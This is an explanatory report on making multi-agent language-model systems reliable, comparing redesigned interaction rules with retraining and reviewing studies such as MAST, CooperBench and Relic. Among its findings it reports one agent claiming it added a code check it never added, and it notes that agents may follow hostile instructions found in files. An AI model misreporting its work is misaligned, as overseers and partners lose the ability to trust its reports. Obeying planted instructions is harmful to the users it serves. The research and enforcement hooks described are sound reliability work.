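# Redesigning interaction rules or retraining models to make multi-agent AI systems reliable

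## What interaction rules and training each change

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that work on a shared task by sending one another messages. Developers have built such systems for software engineering, planning and the simulation of social behavior. These systems can fail in ways that a single program cannot. For example, two agents may overwrite each other's work, or agree on an answer that either one would have rejected if it had all the facts. To prevent such failures, a developer can change the rules for how the agents interact or train the models themselves, though many developers have access to only one of these remedies.

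### Agents, harnesses and messages

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop that can send messages, use tools and act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls the model, reads the reply, runs whatever tool the reply requests and puts the result into the next prompt. The model picks the steps while the agent runs, so the same agent may take different steps on the same task on different days, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out.

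To connect several agents, a developer typically gives each one a role, instructions, background information and a set of tools. The developer then chooses a communication structure, which determines which agents receive which messages and in what order. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked with three common designs in *Repair or Resample?*: open conversation among the agents (a framework called AG2), a fixed sequence or hierarchy of tasks (CrewAI), and a central orchestrator that plans and delegates (Magentic-One). OpenAI's library for building agents includes a simpler arrangement called the handoff. Willison describes it in *OpenAI Agents SDK* as one agent passing execution to another, almost as if the second agent were a tool.

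*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same codebase. When one agent sends a message, the harness passes it through a database and includes it in the other agent's next prompt. Nothing else is sent with it, so any fact the sender leaves out is missing from the text the recipient's model runs on.

### How two agents choose the wrong supplier

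In a constructed example, two agents at a manufacturer must order a batch of pumps from the cheaper of two suppliers. Both agents have the quotes, which are $90,000 from Northgate and $100,000 from Harbor. Only the purchasing agent's files show that Northgate's quote omits $6,000 of freight, and only the quality agent's files show that Northgate's pumps need $7,000 of extra inspection. Each agent adds the one cost it can see and still finds Northgate cheaper, at $96,000 or $97,000. With both costs included, Northgate comes to $103,000, so the order should go to Harbor.

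The harness starts both agents with the same instruction, to agree on the cheaper supplier and place the order. The purchasing agent writes, "Northgate comes out cheaper on my figures. Do you agree?" The harness adds this message to the quality agent's prompt, and the quality agent replies, "Yes, it is cheaper on mine too. Go ahead." The purchasing agent calls the ordering tool, and the manufacturer overpays by $3,000. Both messages were true and nobody made an arithmetic error, but asking what the figures included would have prevented the overpayment.

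Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, and people are bad at it too. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* cites a review of 65 studies in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only one member held. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark that gives hidden-profile tasks to AI agents. It was run on 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-4.1, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Groups with split facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. People were also tested on three of the tasks. GPT-4.1 agents were more accurate than people when given every fact at the start (73.3% against 60.4%), but less accurate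 when the facts were split and had to be shared in discussion (23.3% against 38.5%).

### The coordination gap

That loss has a name. The coordination gap is the score of one agent given the whole task minus the score of a team given the same task in parts. Suppose the manufacturer sets up 100 test purchases. One agent with all the files picks the right supplier in 90 of them, and the pair with split files does so in 60. The gap is 30 points. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, write the same quantity for a model M and a task T as

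gap(M, T) = solo score(M, T) − team score(M, T)

where each score is an average over 50 runs. They also divide the gap by the solo score, which in the example gives 30/90, a loss of one third. It matters which version a paper reports. Khatua and colleagues put the success rate of paired agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25%, "around 50% lower" than one agent doing both jobs. As a relative loss, that implies a solo rate near 50% and a gap of 25 points. If the 50 are percentage points, the solo rate was 75% and the gap is twice as large.

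Benchmarks also differ in what they divide between agents. CooperBench divides the work, so each agent could finish its own feature, but problems arise when the two sets of edits are combined. Sun and colleagues divide the information. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) does the same, giving each of two agents a map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden. A 30-point gap on one kind of task is weak evidence about performance on the other.

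The averaging is needed because the same system can behave differently from one run to the next. When Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed multi-agent runs, with the model deepseek-v4-flash at its least random setting, the same failure recurred in only 68% of the reruns. A pair of agents that orders from Northgate on Monday may order from Harbor on Tuesday even without a repair, so one good run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked.

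HiddenBench and CooperBench tested models from 2025, and no known rerun of either covers the stronger models of 2026. Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, including one from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On their puzzles, the gap between solo and group performance shrank steadily as models got more capable. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success in groups, and the best lost less but still lost some. Li and colleagues, however, found no dependable link between a model's solo ability and its performance in a group. It is therefore unclear whether better models alone would close the gap.

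### Rules that agents can ignore and rules that they cannot

An interaction rule specifies who may speak or act, when, in what form, with what authority, or with what consequence. A protocol is a set of these rules that governs one joint task. The supplier pair already had a minimal protocol, in which either agent could propose and a single "yes" was enough to release the order. A developer can improve a protocol in four main ways.

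- Turn-taking settles who sends a message or acts next, and when the exchange ends.
- A role specification states what an agent is responsible for and what it may decide.
- A repair move is a turn that detects or corrects a misunderstanding, such as a question, a confirmation or a recalculation.
- Escalation passes a decision to a person or agent with more authority or information.

Interaction rules and training each come in two forms. A requested rule is written in the agents' instructions and works only if they comply. The surrounding software applies an enforced rule whatever the agents choose. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction makes a violation less likely but cannot block one. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) locates the difference in execution. A programming language guarantees that a ten-step loop runs ten times, whereas a model instructed to do something ten times will probably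 do so. Long lists of instructions make compliance less reliable because each added rule competes with the others for the model's attention.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives the same advice to users of the company's coding agent. A written prohibition usually works, but it can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file the agent opens contains hostile instructions. For anything that must never happen, the company recommends a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's guide to hooks shows one that cancels the call and another that sends it to the user for approval. The guide also describes hooks in which a second Claude model makes the decision, so the software guarantees that a check takes place, but the result still depends on a model's judgment.

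Developers rely heavily on prompts that ask a model to follow a rule without enforcing it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and human reviewers checked every step. The paper grades constraints by strength. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model. A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or correcting violations. A capability-bound constraint is one that the agent cannot break because it never received the tool to do so. Of the constraints that belonged to the prompt, 67% were prompt-only. The systems enforced 78% of their constraints overall, but 63% of the constraints that the calls needed were missing or too weak. Developers therefore have to choose the right rules as well as enforce them. For example, the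 coding agent Codewhale checked whether a model's reply contained Python code, then ran the code without checking whether anyone had approved it.

### Repairing the order with a rule

For the supplier pair, the requested version adds one sentence to both agents' instructions, telling them to list every cost in their files for each supplier before naming one. If both agents comply, the $6,000 and the $7,000 appear side by side and the sum is correct. In an enforced version, the harness keeps the ordering tool locked until each agent has submitted a cost form. In a stronger enforced version, the harness copies both sets of cost records into the opening messages, so disclosure doesn't depend on the agents.

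Li and colleagues tested methods similar to the first and last of these on GPT-4.1. On three tasks, instructing agents to share all information raised accuracy to 46.7%, from 23.3% with ordinary discussion. On a set of 18 tasks, automatically including each agent's information in its first message raised accuracy to 92.6%, from 3.7% with ordinary discussion. Because the task sets differ, the gap between 46.7% and 92.6% doesn't measure what enforcement adds. The second result shows that these agents could combine the facts well once they had them.

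The rule adds a little text and an extra message to every purchase. More seriously, a developer has to work out in advance what the agents ought to disclose. A form with fields for freight and inspection has nowhere to put the news that Northgate is close to bankruptcy. Copying everything avoids this problem while the files are short, but becomes expensive when they run to thousands of pages. The rule also doesn't change the models, so the same pair may well agree too early again on a different task without the form.

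### Repairing the order with training

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. An interaction rule changes the text that goes into the model, or what the software does with the text that comes out. Participant training changes the weights, so the same prompt leads to different behavior.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of material. In its simplest form, a developer collects examples of good conduct and adjusts the model's weights until it is more likely to produce similar messages. Here, the examples would be transcripts in which the purchasing agent opens by stating the freight cost. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and doesn't need such examples. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts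 the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When copies of one model play every role in the interaction, the method is called self-play.

To repair the supplier pair this way, a developer would write a program that generates thousands of purchases with different firms, costs and divisions of the files. Two copies of the model attempt each purchase and receive a reward of 1 if the order goes to the cheaper supplier and 0 if it doesn't. Attempts succeed more often when one copy mentions a cost missing from the other's files, so such messages become more common over many rounds. The process is wasteful because the reward applies to the whole exchange. A successful attempt contains both the message about the $7,000 inspection and the message "Go ahead," and a crude algorithm strengthens both equally. Working out how much each message or action contributed to a shared result is called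 credit assignment, and some training methods address it by scoring individual messages.

Training costs more than changing the interaction rules. It requires access to the weights, tasks whose answers a program can check, and computing time for many practice runs. The developer must then retest the model's other abilities, because the same weights are used for everything else it does. Training might instill a habit that carries over to situations for which nobody wrote a form, so that the bankruptcy news comes up too, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

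A trained agent can still call the ordering tool without having disclosed anything, because training makes good conduct more likely but does not make bad conduct impossible. In that respect, training resembles a requested rule more than an enforced one. Its effects are also tied to the model population, meaning the particular model or mix of models used as agents. If the manufacturer switches to another vendor's model next year, it loses the benefit of the training, but the lock on the ordering tool still works. A model that practiced only with copies of itself may also have picked up habits that suit those copies and confuse everyone else.

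### Who can use which remedy

A company that has a model's weights, either because it developed the model or because the weights are openly published, can both redesign the interaction rules and retrain the model. A company that rents a closed model from a vendor controls the instructions and the harness, but it can train the model only if the vendor sells fine-tuning, and only in the ways the vendor allows.

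Developers who only rent access to models can still improve coordination a good deal. Sun and colleagues rented access to all 11 of their models and did no fine-tuning. They added four clauses to the agents' instructions: make only claims that trace back to stated facts, ask the partner for missing information, write out the combined picture before deciding, and recompute the answer before accepting it. These requested rules recovered 38% of the coordination gap (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). More than half of the gap probably remained, and the study doesn't establish how much of it enforcing the rules or training the models would have closed.

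The position is weakest for a company whose agents deal with another firm's agents. Suppose an outside broker holds the freight cost and uses its own agent to communicate with the manufacturer's. The manufacturer cannot edit that agent's instructions, harness or weights. Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a protocol on agents controlled by several parties, so agents will need to be able to work out how to communicate as they go. The researchers see developing this ability as partly a job for training. They are right about the broker's agent, but the manufacturer still controls its own side. Its harness can hold an order until the broker's figures arrive, though it cannot ensure that the broker reports them fully or honestly. If a third company runs the marketplace where the two agents meet, that company can require both to use a set form. Training the manufacturer's agent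 to ask what a quote leaves out would help with any broker willing to answer, but a manufacturer that rents its model may be unable to train it.

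## The case for redesigning the rules

A manufacturer that rents its model may be able to change only the rules. Advocates of redesign think it should start with the rules even if it could train the model. In their view, a multi-agent system often fails because of its developer's choices about which agent gets which facts, who can end the discussion, and whether anyone checks the result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study that advocates often cite, compares these systems to human organizations, which can fail badly even when every member is capable. If the comparison holds, a better model in the same arrangement will repeat many of the same mistakes.

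### Cheap to change and open to inspection

Rules are quick and inexpensive to change. To make the supplier agents list their costs, a developer edits two prompts or writes a form, reruns the test purchases, and reverts the edit if the results get worse. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran five protocols on 100 forecasting questions in a little over three hours, spending $109.65 on model calls. They also cite Daunis and colleagues, who reported that their specialized language for describing agent workflows cut development time on an e-commerce system by 67% compared with ordinary code. That comparison is not evidence about the cost of training.

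Auditors can also inspect an enforced rule directly. They can read the supplier harness to confirm that no order goes out without two cost forms, and check the logs to see which agent filed each one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that a regulated firm may have to show who decided what. A trained habit is much harder to find in a model's weights, so the developer mostly has to infer it from behavior. The advantage is smaller when agents are only asked to follow a rule, because the auditor still has to check whether they complied.

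Rules also work with models that a developer cannot train. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define a protocol by each agent's inputs and outputs, without reference to the model inside, so a developer can try one protocol with several vendors' models. A written protocol also helps when the agents run on different models, because the developer can specify which roles may use a certain tool or handle certain content.

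These arguments would matter little if the rules were rarely at fault, and advocates rely mainly on a count of failures to show that the rules often are.

### What the MAST study counted

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces (logs of individual runs) from seven open-source frameworks: AG2, AppWorld, ChatDev, HyperAgent, Magentic-One, MetaGPT and OpenManus. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. These are benchmark results, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe them as failure rates "in production."

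To describe the failures, the team built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed list of errors, named the problems they saw, and revised the names as more cases came in. Three annotators at a time labeled the same traces, compared their answers and sharpened the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement after discounting the matches that luck would produce:

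κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on half of the labels by chance and actually agree on 94%, kappa is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. A value this high means trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but it is not evidence that a label identifies the cause of a failure. The team then used a language model to label traces on a larger scale.

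The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists the shares from the 1,600-trace version. One run can contain several failures.

| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
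| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The categories and their shares changed as the project grew, so a difference of a few points between categories means little. An early workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five systems and sorted 18 failure modes into four categories. A later version had the current 14 modes and three categories, but its shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and it called the largest category "specification issues." The July 2026 synthesis *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais) still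 gives those older shares.

The shares also depend on which systems the team chose. Withholding information accounts for under 1% of the failures in MAST, but the supplier agents failed in this way. A benchmark that splits the facts between agents would presumably produce many more of these failures.

### The claim that 79% of failures are not the model's fault

The widely circulated figure of 79% appears to come from adding the older shares for specification (41.8%) and misalignment (36.9%), which total 78.7%. Tian Pan (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, rounds the total to 79% and attributes those failures to specification and coordination, "not compute limits or model capability." Hayes uses the figure in the headline *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call it the study's main result. The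 latest shares for the same two categories total 76.5%.

The mistake in the reasoning matters more than the update. MAST has no category for the limits of the model, so adding up its categories cannot give the share of failures that the model caused. Saying that 79% of failures were not due to the model implies that the other 21% were. But those are verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong answer, and a missing check can cause them as easily as a weak model can.

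Several of the failure modes in the 79% also look like model weaknesses. An agent that disobeys its task or role, repeats a finished step, or acts against its own reasoning may be running on a model that follows instructions poorly. In the latest version, those four modes make up 42.2 of the 76.5 points. A developer could reduce them with rules, such as having the harness block repeated tool calls, but a better model might also reduce them without any change to the harness.

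An error analysis in *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, shows how hard it is to assign blame for failures. AgentVerse, one of the methods, first asks the model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. In tests with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, format errors made up 57% of AgentVerse's failures on the MATH benchmark, and wrong answers made up the rest. A developer could blame the model for failing to follow a simple format, or the design for depending on a format the model could not reliably produce. Either more tolerant parsing or a stronger model could plausibly fix the format errors.

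The closest thing to a later retest also suggests that failures depend on the model. Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that handles IT incidents, running the same design with three models of different ability. According to Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, traces from Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 failure modes on average, against 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, the system was an agent working with tools, so this is only indirect evidence about failures between agents.

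Experiments that deliberately cause failures give better evidence about causes than logs do. Meiklejohn contrasts MAST with MAS-FIRE, a study that planted faults in systems running GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. In that study, both the architecture and the model affected the outcome. A newer taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows a failure to carry several labels because several causes may interact. The paper presents the taxonomy as a diagnostic tool that does not guarantee reliability.

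### What changing the rules achieved

A design change may fix a failure labeled a "system design issue," but only a trial can show whether it does. Cemri and colleagues ran two such trials, and in each they tested a rewritten prompt and then a new communication structure.

The first trial used ChatDev, whose agents play the chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer and reviewer of a simulated software company. Work passes from one phase to the next without returning. The team rewrote the role prompts to enforce the hierarchy, so that a subordinate would no longer end a discussion early. They then let work loop back until the chief technology officer was satisfied with the response to every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

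On a set of 32 programming projects, the original ChatDev succeeded 25.0% of the time. The new prompts raised this to 34.4% and the loop to 40.6%. The headline gain of 15.6% is in percentage points (the relative improvement is 62.5%) and means that ChatDev went from 8 working programs to 13. Chance could explain a difference of that size. Even if the new version lost none of the original eight, a sign test on the five gains gives a p-value of about 0.06. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems on which ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the new prompts added 0.7 points and the loop 1.9.

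The second trial used AG2 on 200 exercises from GSM-Plus, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In the original setup, a student agent and an assistant that could run Python solved about 84.5% of the exercises. A clearer prompt with a section on verification added about 5 percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new structure replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. It added 4 to 5 points with GPT-4o but less than 1 point with GPT-4. The value of the redesign therefore depended on the model, which makes it hard to treat the two separately. No known rerun of either trial uses a model from 2026.

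These results support a modest case for redesigning the rules. A few prompt edits, or one new loop, raised scores without any training, but the best version of ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 projects. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes are insufficient and called for more fundamental redesign. That may be the right response, but their trials did not test it, and the remaining failures are equally consistent with models that were too weak for the job.

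Albayaydh and colleagues interpret the study as calling for changes, such as better "social reasoning" between agents, that go deeper than adjusting prompts or protocols. Social reasoning seems at least as much an ability of the model as a property of the rules, so their interpretation could also support training. They reviewed 27 papers and found that adding agents, tools or computation did not reliably help. Changes to the architecture or training were more likely to work when they targeted a specific, well-diagnosed failure.

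Developers can use MAST to label failures before and after a rule change and see which ones went away. MAST's creators recommend a similar use. Cemri, Pan and Stoica argue that developers without a diagnosis fall back on "blind prompting tweaks," which fix one problem and create another. Other researchers draw a broader conclusion. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, cites MAST as a reason to rely on redundancy and consensus rather than on improving individual agents, but MAST's trials did not compare those two options.

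### Treating coordination as a separate layer

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take a more systematic approach to the same problem. They divide a multi-agent system into three layers. The information layer contains the data and tools. The agent layer contains the models and their role prompts. Between them is the coordination layer, which a developer specifies by answering seven questions:

- What agents are there, and what form do their inputs and outputs take?
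- Who may send messages to whom?
- Who has the authority to make each decision?
- Do the agents act in rounds, in response to messages, or independently?
- How does the system combine their outputs?
- When does the exchange end?
- What happens if an agent times out, sends a malformed reply or keeps disagreeing?

For the supplier pair, this exercise reveals the weak points before any payment is made. The exchange ends at the first "yes," and the rules have no step for handling an incomplete answer.

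Keeping the layers separate also allows a fairer experiment. Designs with more agents often also give those agents more tools or longer transcripts, so a better score may come from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave every protocol the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template, questions and limit on the length of each reply. They varied the coordination and let each protocol use as much computation as its structure required.

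The agents had to estimate the probability of 100 events from Polymarket, an online prediction market where people bet on yes-or-no questions. Every event resolved after the model's training data ended. The agents could see the market's price and its history but could not search the web. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

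| Protocol | How it works | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer alone, and the software combines their forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
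| Peer-critique debate | Three agents read one another's forecasts and revise them | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus alignment | Three agents revise until they nearly agree, for up to three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market price by itself scored 0.152, so none of the protocols beat it. The differences between protocols were not statistically significant either. The smallest p-value in the ten pairwise t-tests was 0.075, before any correction for multiple comparisons. A less conventional bootstrap analysis did find a difference between consensus alignment and three of the other protocols, but only at the 95% level and again without correction. The researchers estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that consensus alignment is worse, and up to about 2,500 to settle most of the other comparisons.

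The orchestrator cost about three times as much as the independent ensemble and did no better, although caching repeated text might narrow the cost difference. A developer can act on this result without knowing the exact ranking.

The study's larger aim was to predict how each protocol would fail. For this, it split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

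Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every protocol. Calibration error is low when, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high when forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Two protocols with the same total can therefore have different weaknesses. Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that forced agreement would erase useful differences of opinion and so lower resolution.

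They count three of their five predictions as upheld, which is generous. Consensus alignment had the lowest resolution, as predicted, but its calibration error was the highest of the five, and they had expected it to be very low. They expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, but its calibration was second worst. Debate lost resolution as predicted, but its calibration didn't improve as they had expected. The prediction for the pipeline depended on how well its first stage performed, so almost any result would have fit. Only the prediction for the independent ensemble held up on both measures, and that could be luck, since each probability band had only about ten questions.

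The effect of changing the rules is clearer on individual questions. One question was whether the price of crude oil would hit $100 in April, which it did. The pipeline gave this an 85% chance, the ensemble 58% and the orchestrator 55%. After exchanging views, the debating agents settled on 12% and the consensus agents on 15%. The agents all ran on the same model and had access to the same information, so discussion seems to have moved them away from a reasonable forecast. However, this is one of three questions the researchers singled out because the protocols disagreed most, and on many others the protocols gave similar answers.

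The task also left out much of what makes coordination difficult. Every agent could look up the same facts, and none had to combine work that others had done separately, as the supplier agents and the paired coders did. The experiment used a single model throughout, so it couldn't compare the effect of new rules with the effect of a better model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to repeat it on at least three frontier models from other developers. No results are known yet, and even that study would use finished models not trained to work under the protocols.

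## The case for training the participants

Redesigning the rules works best when a developer knows in advance what might go wrong. The supplier agents' cost form, for example, has no field for reporting a possible bankruptcy. Advocates of training expect this problem to get worse as tasks get larger. Two agents that edit the same codebase all day make thousands of small choices that could clash, and no developer can write a rule for each one. Advocates want models to notice when a change affects someone else and mention it, as a good human colleague would.

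Supporters of training also worry that good rules can hide agents' inability to cooperate. A fixed pipeline may produce working software from agents that cannot settle a disagreement, and the developer finds out only when a task doesn't fit the pipeline. Khatua and colleagues write in their CooperBench paper that imposed protocols "mask rather than solve" the problem. Developers also can't impose rules on agents they don't control, so an agent that deals with an outside broker's agent has to cope with a partner that follows no agreed procedure.

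The case for training assumes that current models lack the skill to cooperate. CooperBench tests that assumption fairly directly, because it gives the agents very few rules to rely on.

### How CooperBench tests a pair of agents

The benchmark's 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task gives each agent one new feature to build. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Software engineers on the research team wrote the features and their tests, as well as combined solutions that pass all the tests, to make sure the two features could coexist. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

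Each agent works on its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's edits. The agents can send each other free-text messages at any time. Each may take up to 100 actions. Software then merges their edits and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. In the solo condition, one agent works on both features.

Khatua and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025. The percentages below treat each count as a share of the 652 tasks.

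| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by a pair | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

These counts show that "around 50% lower" is a rounded relative loss for the GPT-5 and Claude pairs, whose coordination gap is about 20 percentage points. The 30% in the paper's abstract is lower because it averages over all the models, including the two Qwen models, which started from lower scores. Even so, the simple average of the five losses in the table is about 43%, and an appendix that adjusts for task difficulty gives 41%, so the 30% must come from some other calculation. The abstract of the October 2026 COLM conference version gives the figure as "at least 30%," which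 fits the counts better.

Pairs lost the most on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly unavoidable, since there is little to lose on tasks that a single agent nearly always fails. The ranking of the models is more informative. MiniMax-M2 was a middling coder but lost more from working in pairs than any other model, including the weaker coders. This is only weak evidence that coding and working with a partner are separate abilities, because just five models were compared.

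### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which didn't raise their success rate. GPT-5 pairs solved about 28% of the tasks with or without messages. Claude pairs solved 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The messages reduced merge conflicts for most models. If the benchmark had used only the standard merge in Git, a common tool for combining code changes, GPT-5 pairs would have succeeded 13.9% of the time without messages and 20.4% with them. But when that merge failed, the benchmark tried keeping both agents' text, then used a small trained model to resolve trivial conflicts. These steps resolved the conflicts of many pairs that had not exchanged messages, which erased the advantage of messaging. A team without such tools might benefit more from messages than the headline result suggests.

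Pairs of agents whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more file paths and line numbers. These are correlations, so forcing every pair to open with a plan might not have the same effect. Agreeing on who edits which lines is the easier part of the job. In one failed run, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values the shared parameters should have, so the merged code didn't work.

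### Why the pairs failed

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes. They attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication.

An expectation failure occurs when an agent has received its partner's plan but works as if the partner weren't carrying it out. For example, one agent said it would call a function that its partner was writing, and the partner said where the function would go. The first agent then wrote its code as though the function would never exist. A commitment failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain it. In a typical communication failure, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

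With only 50 runs, the ranking of the three causes is uncertain. The labels describe what the agents did wrong but don't show what would fix it. Training might teach an agent to keep its promises, but a harness could also compare each claim with the actual edits before passing it on.

Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that existing training may cause some expectation failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot check, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. On CooperBench, however, an agent has to rely on its partner's account of code it cannot see. If the hypothesis is right, this wariness makes models worse at cooperating, and the remedy would be to change the training.

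The paper also states that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, which would count against rules that agents are merely asked to follow. The team started with a basic prompt and added instructions as it saw agents fail. The final version told agents to share their approach early, name exact line ranges and send a summary before stopping. The appendix reports fewer conflicts and better compliance but gives no success rates from before and after the changes, so how much they affected task success is unknown. All the published scores already include the benefit of the final prompt.

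In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The tasks must have been easy, since the best pairs solved only 28% of the full benchmark. If each new agent also brought a new feature that had to pass, some decline was inevitable. If two features pass independently and both pass 68.6% of the time, each passes about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all pass 57% of the time and four would all pass 47% of the time. The measured rates are lower, so the extra agents probably did some harm beyond adding features.

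The strongest evidence that agents lack a skill is in the COLM version of the paper. Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10, so capable partners could evidently manage divided work even when isolated from each other.

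Besides training, the researchers propose that agents make commitments their partners can verify, by pasting in the exact form of a new function, agreeing in advance where each piece of code will go, and checking the integration before declaring the work safe. These are interaction rules, and software could enforce at least the last of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the team recommends contract-like agreements and better integration checks as well as training that rewards coordination.

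### Later CooperBench results

Later runs cover stronger models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on 47 of the tasks, using Opus 4.6 throughout. One agent solved 26 tasks, and a pair under the original rules solved 13. The newer model therefore still solved only half as many tasks when it worked with a copy of itself.

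The pair did much better under Relic, which changes the rules but not the model's weights. When agents run into a coordination problem, they can propose a rule, which software enforces once the team approves it. For CooperBench, Relic also required the agents to review each other's code and sign off on the same merged version. Pairs working this way solved 28 of the 47 tasks, up from 13. That improvement is hard to explain by chance, although their lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be chance. Because Relic changed many things at once, we can't tell from this result which rule helped.

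The full-benchmark comparison is harder to interpret because Du and colleagues compared different models and first removed 183 tasks they judged faulty. Relic with Opus 4.6 solved 79.1% of the remaining tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 59.1% as a pair of equal agents sharing code through Git, and 74.4% as a team with a lead agent and a shared task list. The audit ran alongside Relic's runs, and Relic had passed only 21 of the removed tasks. Including those tasks and counting missing results as failures would lower Relic's score to about 60%.

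Some of the faults in the tasks look real. In one set, the instructions named a parameter "compress" while the hidden test called it "compression." Errors like this hurt single agents as well as pairs, so they don't by themselves explain the coordination gap. They are harder to reconcile with human pairs solving 9 out of 10 tasks, unless those pairs mostly worked on tasks without such errors.

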